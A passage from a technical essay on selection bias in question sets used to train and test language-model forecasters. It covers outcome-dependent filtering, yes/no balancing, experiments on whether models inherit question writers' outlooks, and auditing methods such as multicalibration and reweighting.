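*Forecast-Dojo* has a milder version of the same problem. Its difficulty filter removes an event if the market's probability for the outcome that actually occurred was typically above about 95%. The filter therefore removes an event when a 97% favourite wins but can keep it when the favourite loses, because the market gave the actual outcome only 3%. The filter removed 188 events. If all of them were 97% favourites that won, about six similar favourites would have lost, making up only 0.3% of the 1,777 events left. The overall effect is small, but the only near-certain favourites left for the model would be ones that lost.

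Afifi and colleagues filtered questions by market price instead of outcome, keeping those priced between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. They hid the price from the model, so the selection depended on information the model didn't have. For example, the news might suggest that an event has a 2% chance. If traders agree, the question is left out, but if they have other information that raises the price to 15%, it stays. If prices are accurate, every event in the set has at least a 10% chance, so the model gets a higher reward on average by never forecasting below 10%. When someone later asks about an event with a 1% chance, a forecast of 10% is ten times too high, although it adds only 0.0081 to the expected Brier score.

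A reference language model can also be used to judge difficulty. Bosse and colleagues planned to drop questions that a simple AI forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. In a larger set, such a filter would make the selection of questions depend on the reference model's forecasts. Suppose the reference model gives a 1% chance to coups in a region where the true chance is 20%. The filter would remove the questions about those coups, including the ones that happened, and the trained model would never be penalized for making the same mistake. If the reference model instead gave coups there a fairly high chance, the questions would stay.

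A question's difficulty can also depend on its format. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* scores difficulty in points, giving a question eight for combining several related markets and six for having more than one correct answer.

### Balancing Yes and No

In a set where most answers are No, a model can look accurate by always answering No. A developer may therefore discard some of the No questions until half the answers are Yes. Paleka and colleagues balanced their data this way to test a classifier's accuracy. Balancing makes the score for guessing easy to interpret in such a test, but with a calibration reward it changes the probabilities the model learns.

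Bosse and colleagues' set had 436 questions that resolved Yes and 1,058 that resolved No. They didn't balance it, but anyone who wanted to would have to discard 622 No questions at random. Every Yes would stay, compared with 41% of the Nos, which multiplies the odds of a Yes by 1,058/436 ≈ 2.43. The best forecasts on the balanced set would be far too high for the original questions:

| True probability | Forecast with the highest reward after balancing |
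|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 71% |

The Brier score makes balancing unnecessary because it already penalizes a model for always forecasting 0%. On the full set, forecasting 0% for every question scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.21 from forecasting 29% for every question.

Turning an event with several possible answers into a yes/no question also requires care. For events on Kalshi, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* picks one option at random and asks whether it will occur. The choice doesn't depend on which option won, so with four options, about a quarter of the questions resolve Yes. A developer who picked the winner half the time would get equal numbers of Yes and No answers but teach the model to give every option too high a probability.

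### From 10,000 questions to 392

Chinmay Karkar and Paras Chopra built the question set in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* to test language models, not to train them. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and other markets, covering January to July 2025. They first removed markets with little trading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then sorted the rest into six categories and marked anything that didn't fit as irrelevant, which left roughly 700. After a second pass with a stricter prompt, 392 remained, about 4% of the original set.

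Many of the removed questions were plainly useless for their intended purpose. One was called "Daily coinflip", and another asked whether its own market would close above 50%. But whether even questions like these are useful depends on the purpose. A coin flip can't show which of two models is the better forecaster, but a calibration reward can use it to penalize a model for a confident forecast.

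The list of categories had a larger effect on the topics. The six categories were politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics. None of them covers disease, climate or natural disasters, and the model was instructed to mark a question as irrelevant if it fitted no category. A question about the number of measles cases might be kept as a matter of public policy, but one about the strength of the next hurricane probably wouldn't. On some platforms, questions about these subjects are not rare. In ForecastBench's question bank, 15% of the Metaculus questions were about health and biology or the environment and energy.

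The stricter prompt defined a relevant question as one about a public, verifiable event. Its examples were elections, matches, earnings, court rulings, awards, economic figures and product releases, nearly all of which come with an official announcement. Judgments about relevance can still be hard to predict. The final set included a question about whether applications to a programme called MATS would open in March, though one model given news articles mistook MATS for a trucking show. Chandak and colleagues might well have removed the question, since they rejected test questions tied too narrowly to one institution or small community.

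When so few questions survive, small differences in pass rates between topics have large effects. If 6% of political questions pass and 3% of scientific ones do, a collection split evenly between the two ends up with two political questions for every scientific one. Karkar and Chopra balanced their six categories after filtering and tested the models on 25 questions from each, but this couldn't restore subjects outside those categories.

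## Checking whether training passes the question writers' outlook to the model

A skewed question set doesn't always produce a skewed model. In the example with topics A and B, a model that fitted each topic separately learned the right probabilities from a nine-to-one mix. Researchers have to measure whether real models pick up the outlook of whoever wrote their questions. Several training studies come close, but none changes the writers while keeping everything else the same.

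### Four things an outlook can mean

Suppose that investors and aid workers each write a year's worth of questions about the same country. Their outlooks could differ in four ways.

Different groups of question writers may pay attention to different things. Investors ask about interest rates, and aid workers ask about food prices and refugees. A model trained only on the investors' questions gets no reward for forecasting refugee numbers well.

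Question writers may also ask about different outcomes of the same events. During a drought, investors might ask whether wheat exports will fall by 10%, while aid workers ask whether the United Nations will declare a famine. Both questions have true answers, but a model trained on one kind of question gets little practice with the other.

The two groups may expect change to happen at different speeds. Writers who overestimate change tend to set early deadlines and high thresholds, so most of their questions resolve No. A model trained on these questions learns to forecast little change, which is the opposite of what the writers expect.

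Finally, they may expect different answers. The investors may all be sure that the government will default on its debt, but a confident forecast of a default still scores badly if it doesn't.

Real outcomes prevent only the last difference, the one about answers. Beliefs can still affect the reward if the developer scores forecasts against a crowd's price, or if the writers' private knowledge determines which questions exist. The other three differences concern what the writers ask, and outcomes don't correct them.

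### What happens when the questions change

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on three versions of their generated questions, with identical settings. The model got worse when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved when trained on 30,000 questions from which they had removed leaked answers. It improved more when trained on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter.

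The leaks explain much of this. Before the rewriting step, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the exact words of the answer. A model can earn a high reward on such questions by copying, which doesn't help it when the answer isn't there. So a defect in the questions can affect what the model learns even though every outcome is true. But a leaked answer is a mistake in the question, so it doesn't show that the writers' outlook passes to the model. The 10,000 fully filtered questions came from Forbes, so if the larger sets had a different mix of outlets, the choice of magazine rather than the filters could explain some of the last improvement.

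Another experiment by Chandak and colleagues comes closer to comparing writers. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no questions written by Manifold users, on open-ended questions a language model wrote from Forbes articles, or on both. They then tested it on open-ended questions from the Guardian and yes/no questions from Metaculus. The Guardian scores below use their reward for named answers, in which higher is better and stating no confidence scores 0.

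| Training questions | Score on Guardian questions | Result on Metaculus questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | – |
| 20,000 from Manifold | 0.004 | Improved |
| 20,000 from Forbes | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on each set mainly helped on test questions of the same format. This is good evidence that how writers divide events into outcomes affects what the model learns. It is much weaker evidence on whether the model picks up the outlook of Manifold's users or Forbes's editors, because the format changed along with the source. The sets also covered different dates. The Manifold questions spanned five years, so the model had probably seen many of the outcomes in its original training data and could answer from memory.

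A small number of questions was enough to deal with the format problem. For their final model, OpenForecaster 8B, Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, less than 4% of the total, to about 52,000 open-ended ones. They put the yes/no questions in separate batches at the end, which they had found was crucial for good results on that format. The influence of each kind of question therefore depends on the order of the questions as well as on its share of the total.

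### Differences between subjects

If a model inherited its question writers' attention, training should improve its forecasts most on the subjects they asked about most. Chandak and colleagues compared the model's accuracy before and after training in each section of the Guardian. The model answered every question three times:

| Section | Questions | Correct answers before training | Correct answers after training |
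|---|---|---|---|
| World news | 20 | 13 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Australian news | 15 | 16 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| US news | 21 | 26 of 63 | 28 of 63 |
| Sport | 37 | 48 of 111 | 48 of 111 |
| Football | 30 | 31 of 90 | 30 of 90 |

The model's gains don't follow the mix of articles in the training set. Forbes and CNN, both American, supplied 47% of the training articles, and no Australian outlet supplied any, yet the model improved slightly more on Australian news than on US news. It didn't improve on sport, although the training articles included sports news. Recent articles may contain little that helps to predict the result of a match.

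These counts are too small to be conclusive, since the Australian and US gains differ by only one answer. The results by kind of answer are similar. Places made up 20% of the answers in training, but the model's correct answers fell from 20 to 19 on the 14 questions that begin with "where" and rose from 11 to 22 on the 25 that begin with "what".

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* reports larger differences between subjects. Karkar and Chopra tested four language models on 25 questions in each of six subjects. Without news articles, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.09 on geopolitics and 0.26 on sports, so it seems to have been far better calibrated on geopolitics.

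ECE is unreliable on 25 questions, however, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster rarely gets the expected number of events in each bin. Suppose such a forecaster gives five forecasts each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In the 10% bin, the expected number of events is half an event, but the actual count must be a whole number. Whether none or one happens, the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 10 percentage points. In the 50% bin, the gap is at least 10 points and averages about 19. On average, the forecaster's ECE across all five bins is about 0.15, although the true calibration error is zero.

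ECE also can't be negative, so these chance gaps don't cancel out when averaged. Splitting the 25 forecasts into ten bins would make the gaps even larger. With 2,500 forecasts at the same five probabilities, chance would add only about 0.014 to ECE.

GPT-5's 0.09 on geopolitics is therefore lower than a perfect forecaster would usually get in this example. Its 0.26 on sports is higher than chance would normally produce, so some of that error is probably real. But chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of six subjects by about 0.11 on average, which is a large part of the observed gap of 0.17. The order of subjects also changed when Karkar and Chopra added news articles. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.16 on geopolitics and fell from 0.17 to 0.12 on politics.

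Some of the results suggest a problem with the confidence figures. Each model had to answer Yes or No and give a confidence between 0 and 1. On geopolitics, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model always picks the answer it considers more likely, its squared error is at most 0.25 when it is right and at most 1 when it is wrong. The worst possible score is then 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Since 0.40 is above that limit, either GPT-4.1 must sometimes have given its answer a probability below 50%, or the scoring must have treated its confidence in No as a probability of Yes. Either would also distort its ECE.

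Karkar and Chopra tested existing models and didn't train them on different questions. A gap between geopolitics and sports could exist before any training with a calibration reward. To attribute such a gap to question writers, a researcher would need to show that it changed depending on whose questions the model trained on.

### Gains on other people's questions

Another way to check for an inherited outlook is to test the model on questions from a different source. If training taught it only the habits of its question writers, the gains should disappear on the new questions.

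Chandak and colleagues designed their main test with this in mind. A different language model wrote its 302 questions, using articles from Al Jazeera, Time, the Independent, Fox News and NDTV, none of which supplied training articles. OpenForecaster 8B was more accurate and better calibrated on these questions than the model it started from. But the training and test questions follow the same instructions. Both sets ask for short, non-numeric answers about events in English-language news, so the test can't detect a habit that comes from those instructions.

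OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on three sets of questions that have nothing to do with the future: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). A newspaper's view of world events could not help a model judge whether it has solved a chemistry problem, so training must also have taught OpenForecaster something general about when to be confident.

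This lesson may be to be less sure when the articles don't settle the question, which is useful on almost any subject. In one of their examples, the model initially gave 85% to South Korea as the country that would face a new 25% US tariff. After 400 training steps it gave South Korea 60%, and after 800 steps it gave China 30%. All three answers were wrong, since the country was India.

An overall improvement in calibration can hide a skew inherited from the question writers. Suppose training removes 15 percentage points of overconfidence on every subject but makes forecasts of new US tariffs 3 points too high. The model will do better on nearly any test, including one about tariffs, so comparing it before and after training would not reveal the 3-point skew.

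Two other models improved on questions from a new source. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on questions generated from news and tested it on questions people wrote for Metaculus. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on a separate benchmark, FutureX.

| Study | Test questions | Brier score before training | Brier score after training |
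|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | 500 generated in the same way as the training set | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 293 written by people for Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| *AlphaBet* | 230 later Polymarket events | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| *AlphaBet* | 343 questions from FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 |

(The *AlphaBet* scores add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so they range from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the others. The FutureX score leaves out 12 open-ended questions.)

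In *Future-as-Label*, the Brier score improved more on Metaculus questions than on generated questions like those used in training. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Metaculus questions cover better-known events, which get more press coverage. ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.060 on the generated questions and from 0.218 to 0.104 on Metaculus, a drop of about 0.11 on both. The Metaculus test also has fewer questions, so chance probably inflates its final ECE more. These results show little sign that the gains depended on one group of question writers.

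But the two sets may share the property that matters most, a low rate of Yes resolutions. About 30% of Metaculus's yes/no questions have historically resolved Yes. In the larger set that Turtel and colleagues later built with the same procedure, the rate was 27.0%. If the untrained model's forecasts were too high on both kinds of question, learning to lower them would help on both. That shift could produce equal drops in ECE, though equal drops don't prove that it happened. A better test would use a set in which 60% of questions resolve Yes, as in Metaculus's pandemic section in spring 2020. A model that had learned only to lower its forecasts would do worse on that set.

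*AlphaBet* has a similar limitation. Its Brier score fell by about 14% on both Polymarket and FutureX, so the gains carried over almost completely. But nearly all the FutureX questions had a fixed set of possible answers, as on Polymarket. FutureX forecasts were always made within a week of the recorded end date, and the median Polymarket forecast was made six days ahead. The model also used the same search tool and archive of English-language news for both. FutureX therefore tests whether the model can handle another source of short-term questions, but not other time scales or ways of asking. Ye and colleagues warn that Polymarket's choice of topics and wording may leave out events that don't interest its users.

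### One model, two question sources

Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with a version of the OpenForecaster method, using 52,183 open-ended questions generated from news. This gives two models that started from the same weights but learned from different kinds of question:

| Training | Brier score on Polymarket events | Brier score on FutureX | Accuracy on Polymarket events | Accuracy on FutureX |
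|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 | 41.6% | 51.3% |
| Questions generated from news | 0.765 | 0.583 | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| Polymarket events | 0.626 | 0.528 | 50.5% | 57.9% |

After training on questions generated from news, the model seemed to get worse at Polymarket's kind of question and better at FutureX's. However, the confidence intervals before and after training overlap on both tests, and the scoring could also explain the difference, so these results are not direct evidence that the source of the questions matters.

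The model trained on news questions names one answer and gives its probability. To get a Brier score on a Polymarket event, Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. Suppose an event has eight options, of which two have a 40% chance, one has a 20% chance and the rest have none. A forecaster who can report all eight probabilities has an expected score of 0.64. One who can report only 40% for one of the two favourites, with the other 60% spread equally over the remaining seven options, has a worse expected score of 0.79. This loss of 0.15 comes entirely from the answer format and is more than four times as large as the drop in performance on Polymarket (0.034).

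FutureX used a different answer format, so this penalty may not apply there. Accuracy doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided, and it rose by just over one percentage point on both tests. The two tests may therefore appear to disagree for reasons unrelated to the questions' topics.

The comparison with *AlphaBet* isn't a fair test of the two question sources either. *AlphaBet*'s reward used only the Brier score and a penalty for badly formatted answers, while the method that trained on news questions gave an extra point for a correct answer. The *AlphaBet* model searched for evidence during training, while the news-trained model read up to five preselected passages. When both could search, the news-trained model averaged 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Ye and colleagues think it gained less because it relied on less evidence.

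### Whether a model learns how often things happen

The question writers' effect on how much change the model expects should be easiest to see when the model has only the question to read. If a model has learned that events of a certain kind rarely happen, it will give them low probabilities even without other information.

Ye and colleagues tested their models this way on the later Polymarket events. Without any articles, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.801 and the *AlphaBet* model had 0.765, an advantage of 0.036 for *AlphaBet*. When both models read the same articles, its advantage was about 0.06. More than half of its improvement in turning articles into probabilities was therefore present when it had no articles to read.

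A forecaster who gives every option the same probability scores 0.771 on these events. The untrained model did worse than that because it was overconfident, and the trained model did about as well. Training could have produced this improvement just by making the model's forecasts less confident, without teaching it how Polymarket questions usually turn out. Only 40 of the 230 events were yes/no questions, so the test gives little evidence about whether the model's probabilities for Yes were too low or too high overall.

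Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured a related tendency in existing models. They wrote 60 short scenarios and asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the opposite. If a model gives s⁺ to the good outcome and s⁻ to the bad one, both in per cent, its score is

s⁺ − (100 − s⁻) = s⁺ + s⁻ − 100.

A consistent model scores zero. Fourteen of the 16 models averaged between 4.2 and 16.6 points, and the other two averaged −5.1 and −7.7. A positive score means that the model overrates whichever event the question mentions, good or bad. For example, a model scores +10 whether it gives 60% to passing and 50% to failing or 50% to passing and 60% to failing. The formula therefore doesn't support Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation of a positive score as optimism.

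That makes the measure more relevant to forecasting questions. The AI models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of 37–42%, but only 29.1% of the questions resolved Yes. A tendency to overrate whatever the question mentions could produce that gap.

Cho and Koshiyama attribute 35.3% of the variation in scores to the model, 24.2% to the individual scenario and only 3.7% to the subject area, such as health or business. So if a question set changes this habit, the change may well show up on subjects the set never covered. The measure can't show whether the forecasts are accurate, though, because the scenarios have no real outcomes.

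The habit can change a great deal after a model's original training on text. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the later training that turns them into chat assistants. The score fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs of Llama models, though the earlier versions of the two largest Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. The results show that different training can push the same habit in opposite directions. They don't show an effect of question writers, because these models weren't trained on rival sets of forecasting questions.

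Chandak and colleagues found a change of this kind in OpenForecaster when they checked whether its forecasts for events up to 2028 were consistent with the rules of probability. Training made the forecasts more consistent on most checks. For example, violations of the rules for two events happening together fell by 75% on one measure. But violations rose by 46% on questions about an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

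One possible reason is that most of its training questions asked for a name or place, so the model had little practice with a question and its negation. If so, the framing of the questions has affected the model. But the check counts violations in both directions together, so it can't show whether the two probabilities now add up to more or less than 1. Scoring the same pairs with Cho and Koshiyama's formula would show which.

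### Changing the reward and keeping the questions

The August 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues did nearly the reverse of the missing experiment, comparing five scoring rules on the same training questions. The trained models had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.173 on the test questions, compared with 0.186 for the untrained model. Changing the scoring rule moved the score by up to 0.008, while training improved it by 0.013 to 0.021.

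The models reached similar scores in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts: bias (whether forecasts are too high or too low overall), information (how well they follow the outcomes), and noise (variation unrelated to the outcomes). Of the five models, the one trained with the Brier score gained most from information, and the one trained with Beta(2,8), which emphasizes errors at low probabilities, gained most from correcting bias. The one trained with the logarithmic score had the least noise.

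Bias correction is the part of training most likely to depend on the share of a set's questions that resolve Yes. If writers choose questions that mostly resolve No, a reward that quickly corrects the model's average forecast will move that average quickly toward the set's low share of Yes answers. Turtel and colleagues note that the Beta(2,8) scoring rule may be especially sensitive to how often the events happen. The same question set might therefore affect one model more than another if they were trained with different scoring rules.

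Chance differences between training runs make this hard to measure. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the Brier and logarithmic scores. The contrast between information and noise remained, but small differences in overall performance changed from run to run. A researcher who compared two groups of writers using one run each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the writers.

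Chandak and colleagues also kept the same questions and changed the reward. When they used only their version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. When they added a point for correct answers, it did so on about 4%. The reward caused this difference, but someone who saw only the first model might conclude that the questions had taught it to expect surprises.

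### An experiment that changes only the writers

In a direct test, two groups with different outlooks, such as the investors and aid workers, would each write several thousand questions before the outcomes are known and record their own forecast for every question. Researchers would then train copies of the same model on each set, with the same reward, news search and number of training steps.

The sets should match in size, format and time horizon. Otherwise the test could repeat the problem with the Manifold and Forbes questions, where several things changed at once. The sets should also contain a similar number of separate events, since a model learns less from 1,000 questions about one election than from 1,000 questions about different events.

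Matching the yes-rates takes more care. Suppose 40% of one set and 25% of the other resolve Yes. Discarding Yes questions from the first set until the rates agree would select questions by their outcomes, and would teach the model trained on that set probabilities that are too low. Researchers could instead ask an independent panel to forecast all the questions in advance, then choose sets whose forecasts have the same average and spread. The yes-rates would then be similar if the panel was equally accurate on both sets.

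Matching the sets' yes-rates also hides part of the effect being tested if one group asks about less likely events because it overestimates change. The researchers should therefore train a second pair of models on the unmatched sets. If the models in this pair disagree more than those in the first, the yes-rate is probably one way the question writers affect the models.

Both models then answer a third set of questions that neither group wrote. This set should cover subjects that both groups asked about, subjects that only one asked about and subjects that neither did. It should include several formats and some groups of questions with high yes-rates. Different results would point to different parts of the writers' outlook:

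| Part of the outlook | Comparison | Result if training passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| What they pay attention to | Subjects that only one group asked about | The model trained on that group's questions forecasts them better |
| How they divide events into outcomes | The same events with different thresholds and formats | Each model does better with its own group's way of asking |
| How much change they expect | Average forecasts on the same yes/no questions | One model's forecasts are higher overall |
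| What they believe the answers are | Questions on which the groups' own forecasts disagree | Each model leans towards its own group's forecasts |

For the last comparison, suppose the investors give a default a 70% chance and the aid workers give it 30%. If both models estimate 50%, neither has learned its group's belief. If the model trained on the investors' questions estimates 54% and the one trained on the aid workers' questions estimates 46%, the models differ by a fifth as much as the groups do. One such question is weak evidence, but the same pattern over hundreds of questions would challenge the claim that training on real outcomes keeps the question writers' beliefs out of the model. Researchers would then have to check whether one group's private knowledge had influenced which questions it asked.

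Comparing the models' forecasts directly takes far fewer questions than comparing their scores. Suppose the forecasts differ by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. About 200 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and the outcomes wouldn't need to be known. Now suppose one model is exactly right and the other is 2 points too high on every question. The error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. If the true probabilities are about 30%, detecting that increase would take roughly 16,000 questions with known outcomes. Outcomes are still needed to find out which model is wrong.

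The researchers would also need to know how much two models differ by chance. They could mix the two groups' questions, split the mixture at random and train a model on each half. If they repeated each training run several times, they could see whether the investors' and aid workers' models differ more than the models from the random halves do.

Researchers could run a smaller version with existing data. Chandak and colleagues have released their 52,183 training questions with links to the source articles, so the questions can be sorted by outlet. If articles from each outlet yielded questions at the same rate, about 23,000 would come from Forbes and 17,000 from the Hindustan Times. The final OpenForecaster training run took roughly 1,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. If computing time is proportional to the number of questions, a run on 17,000 would take about 300 hours.

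The same language model wrote both sets of questions from the same instructions, so differences between the trained models would mostly reflect the newspapers. Researchers could study the instructions instead by giving two language models the same articles but different prompts. For example, one prompt could request questions about events that would affect investors, and the other about events that would affect people in need of aid. Neither experiment would fully replace one with human writers, who may differ in their private knowledge and choice of deadlines in ways that a prompt doesn't reproduce.

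## Auditing and correcting a question set

Developers can check a question set for skew and correct part of it, even though nobody has yet run the experiment that would show how much of its question writers' outlook a model picks up. They should start before collecting any questions, because some of the later checks depend on decisions that developers could easily tailor to the results once they have seen them.

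### Writing down the target population

The developer first writes down which kinds of question the model should be calibrated on and how much each kind should count. For the trade ministry that reviews every pending negotiation once a month, the target could be questions asking whether the parties to each negotiation on its register on the first of the month will sign within 90 days. A target of just "20% trade policy" would be too loose, because a set of questions about deals in the headlines would also meet it.

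The document should record who chose the target and when, because a developer who writes the document after collecting the questions can just describe the set they already have.

Unlike most question sets, ForecastBench has a published sampling rule. Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers of questions from each of their nine sources "to ensure representativeness". Each round is therefore representative of those sources, but it may not be representative of what a particular user would ask.

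Choosing a target is a value judgement. If the ministry weights negotiations by the value of the trade involved, forecasts about small countries will hardly count. A developer who states no target still makes such a judgement, because a plain average weights each topic by its share of the questions that survived filtering. Critics can dispute a stated target, and if the developer reports results by group, they can also recalculate the overall result with different weights.

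Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.15 on deals with large economies and 0.19 on deals with small ones, while a second model scores 0.16 on both. The first model is better if large economies get 90% of the weight (0.154 against 0.160), but the second is better if the weights are equal (0.160 against 0.170). If the ministry published both averages, a small trading partner could object specifically to the 90% weight, which it could not do if the ministry published only the first average.

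### Comparing the set with the target

Next, the developer counts the questions by topic, region, time horizon and source, and compares the counts with the target. The comparison shows which kinds of questions are missing, and someone then has to write them.

Counting questions by one attribute at a time can fail to reveal missing combinations. Suppose the target is split evenly between Europe and Africa, and each half is split evenly between short-term and long-term questions. A set of 500 short-term questions about Europe and 500 long-term questions about Africa has the right share of each region and each horizon, but it has no long-term questions about Europe and no short-term questions about Africa.

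Counting the questions in every combination soon becomes impractical. Eight topics, six regions and four horizons make 192 combinations, so a set of 7,076 questions, like the one Turtel and colleagues used, would average about 37 per combination. The developer has to decide in advance which combinations matter.

The table should also include the yes-rate, but it means little without an outside comparison. Suppose the ministry's register lists 400 past negotiations, of which 20 ended in a signature. The developer finds that the question set includes 16 of those 20 and 38 of the other 380, which are selection rates of 80% and 10%. About 30% of the questions (16 of 54) resolve Yes, although only 5% of the negotiations succeeded.

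This check can measure outcome-dependent selection, which nobody can detect from the question set alone. But it requires a complete list of events, and no such list exists for secret ceasefire talks or abandoned coup plots.

### Testing for shortcuts

A developer can check whether the wording gives away the answers by repeating a test by Paleka and colleagues. In that test, a small classifier that saw no news articles beat chance by much more on back-generated questions than on platform questions. With 1,000 test questions, half of which resolve Yes, a classifier that had learned nothing would usually score between 47% and 53%.

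Some patterns in the wording reflect how often certain kinds of events happen, so a higher score doesn't prove the questions are defective. The developer therefore has to read the questions on which the classifier is most confident. If they contain exact addresses or oddly precise numbers, the wording is probably the problem.

The fix is to rewrite or remove every question of that type, regardless of how it resolved. Removing only the questions the classifier gets right would select by outcome, just as a difficulty filter does when it drops every easy question.

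A low score is only partly reassuring, since a large language model may find patterns that a small classifier misses. The test also can't detect selection that doesn't affect the wording, such as when the journalist chooses questions based on private tips about trade deals.

### Checking calibration group by group

A single calibration figure can hide errors that cancel out. In the nine-to-one example, averaging each topic separately would show that forecasts were 2 percentage points too high on topic A and 18 points too low on topic B.

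Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned this idea into a formal requirement called multicalibration. They studied algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether somebody will repay a loan. A lender could use a poor community's average repayment rate as the forecast for every member. The forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for the members most likely to repay.

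Multicalibration begins with a collection of groups, which may overlap. For a group S and a forecast value v, let S_v be the members of S that received the forecast v. The forecasts are multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group S in the collection and every value v,

|v − average of q over S_v| ≤ α,

where q is the true probability. (The full definition makes an allowance for forecast values that occur too rarely to check.) For forecasting questions, the groups might be "about Asia", "more than 90 days ahead" and "written from a Forbes article", and one question could belong to all three.

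Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also provide an algorithm for correcting forecasts. In outline, it finds a group and a forecast value for which the average is off by more than the tolerance, shifts those forecasts to close the gap, and searches again. If the shifted forecasts make up a share s of the set and were wrong by d on average, the average of (p − q)² falls by s × d². In the example, moving A down by 0.02 and B up by 0.18 lowers it by

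0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036,

which is all of the model's remaining loss above the optimum. Correcting calibration in this way therefore doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

An auditor must group questions using only information available when the forecast is made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities over ten days. One is given an 80% chance of rain each day and gets rain on eight days, while the other is given a 20% chance and gets rain on two, so both forecasts match the results. The mayor of the rainier city complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny. For the same reason, an auditor can't fault a model for its forecasts on "elections that ended in an upset".

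Auditors should also name the groups before they look at the results, because anyone who searches enough groups will find a large gap by luck. With 20 groups and five bins of forecasts in each, there are 100 gaps to test. About five would appear significant at the 5% level even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

Small groups require far more data. In a first, crude version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples needed is at most of the order of

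log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. They go on to improve this bound, but it illustrates the general pattern. Doubling the number of groups adds little, while halving the size of the smallest one multiplies the bound by 64.

Multicalibration cannot repair biased data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish bias in the data from bias that arises during learning, and address only the second. If 30% of the questions about trade deals resolve Yes because of selection bias, a model that forecasts 30% for them will pass the multicalibration test.

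### Reweighting the questions

If the set contains every kind of question in the target but in the wrong proportions, the developer can weight the questions to correct this. Suppose the set has 900 questions on topic A and 100 on topic B, and the target is an even split. Each question's weight is its topic's share of the target divided by its topic's share of the set, which is about 0.56 for A and 5 for B. Each topic then has a total weight of 500.

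The price is a noisier average, because half of it now depends on only 100 questions. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²)

≈ 360.

The weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 360 questions, if scores vary equally within both topics. The loss grows quickly as the set becomes more lopsided:

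| Questions on A | Questions on B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | – | – | – |

In the last row, no weight can help, because any weight multiplied by zero questions is still zero.

The same formula shows which questions to collect next. With 900 questions on topic A and 100 on topic B, adding 100 on topic B would raise the effective sample size from 360 to about 655, while adding 100 on topic A instead would raise it only to 364.

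Standard GRPO cancels these weights because it divides the rewards for each question by their spread. Multiplying a question's rewards by 5 also multiplies their spread by 5, so the division removes the weight. The developer must either remove the division, as Turtel and colleagues did, or apply the weight after it. Showing the model each topic B question five times isn't a good substitute, because it will already have learned the outcomes by the later passes.

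Weighting is most useful when the model can't fit each topic separately. If it can, the weights mostly add noise. Weighting also magnifies any skew within a topic. If all 100 questions on topic B came from one newspaper, that newspaper's choices would determine half of the reward.

### Correcting for a different yes-rate

A model may learn from a set with one yes-rate and then answer questions with another. Xu and colleagues list calibration under this kind of change between training and use among the needs for future work. In one special case, the correction is simple. If the yes-rate was r in training and is t in the target population, Bayes' rule gives

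corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × [t/(1 − t)] / [r/(1 − r)].

Suppose 27% of the model's training questions resolved Yes, but half of the target questions do. A forecast of 0.40 has odds of 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67. The correction multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.70, which gives odds of 1.80 and a probability of about 0.64.

The formula assumes that the two sets differ only in their proportions of questions that resolve Yes and No. Questions that resolve Yes must have the same mix of topics, wording and news coverage in both sets, and so must questions that resolve No.

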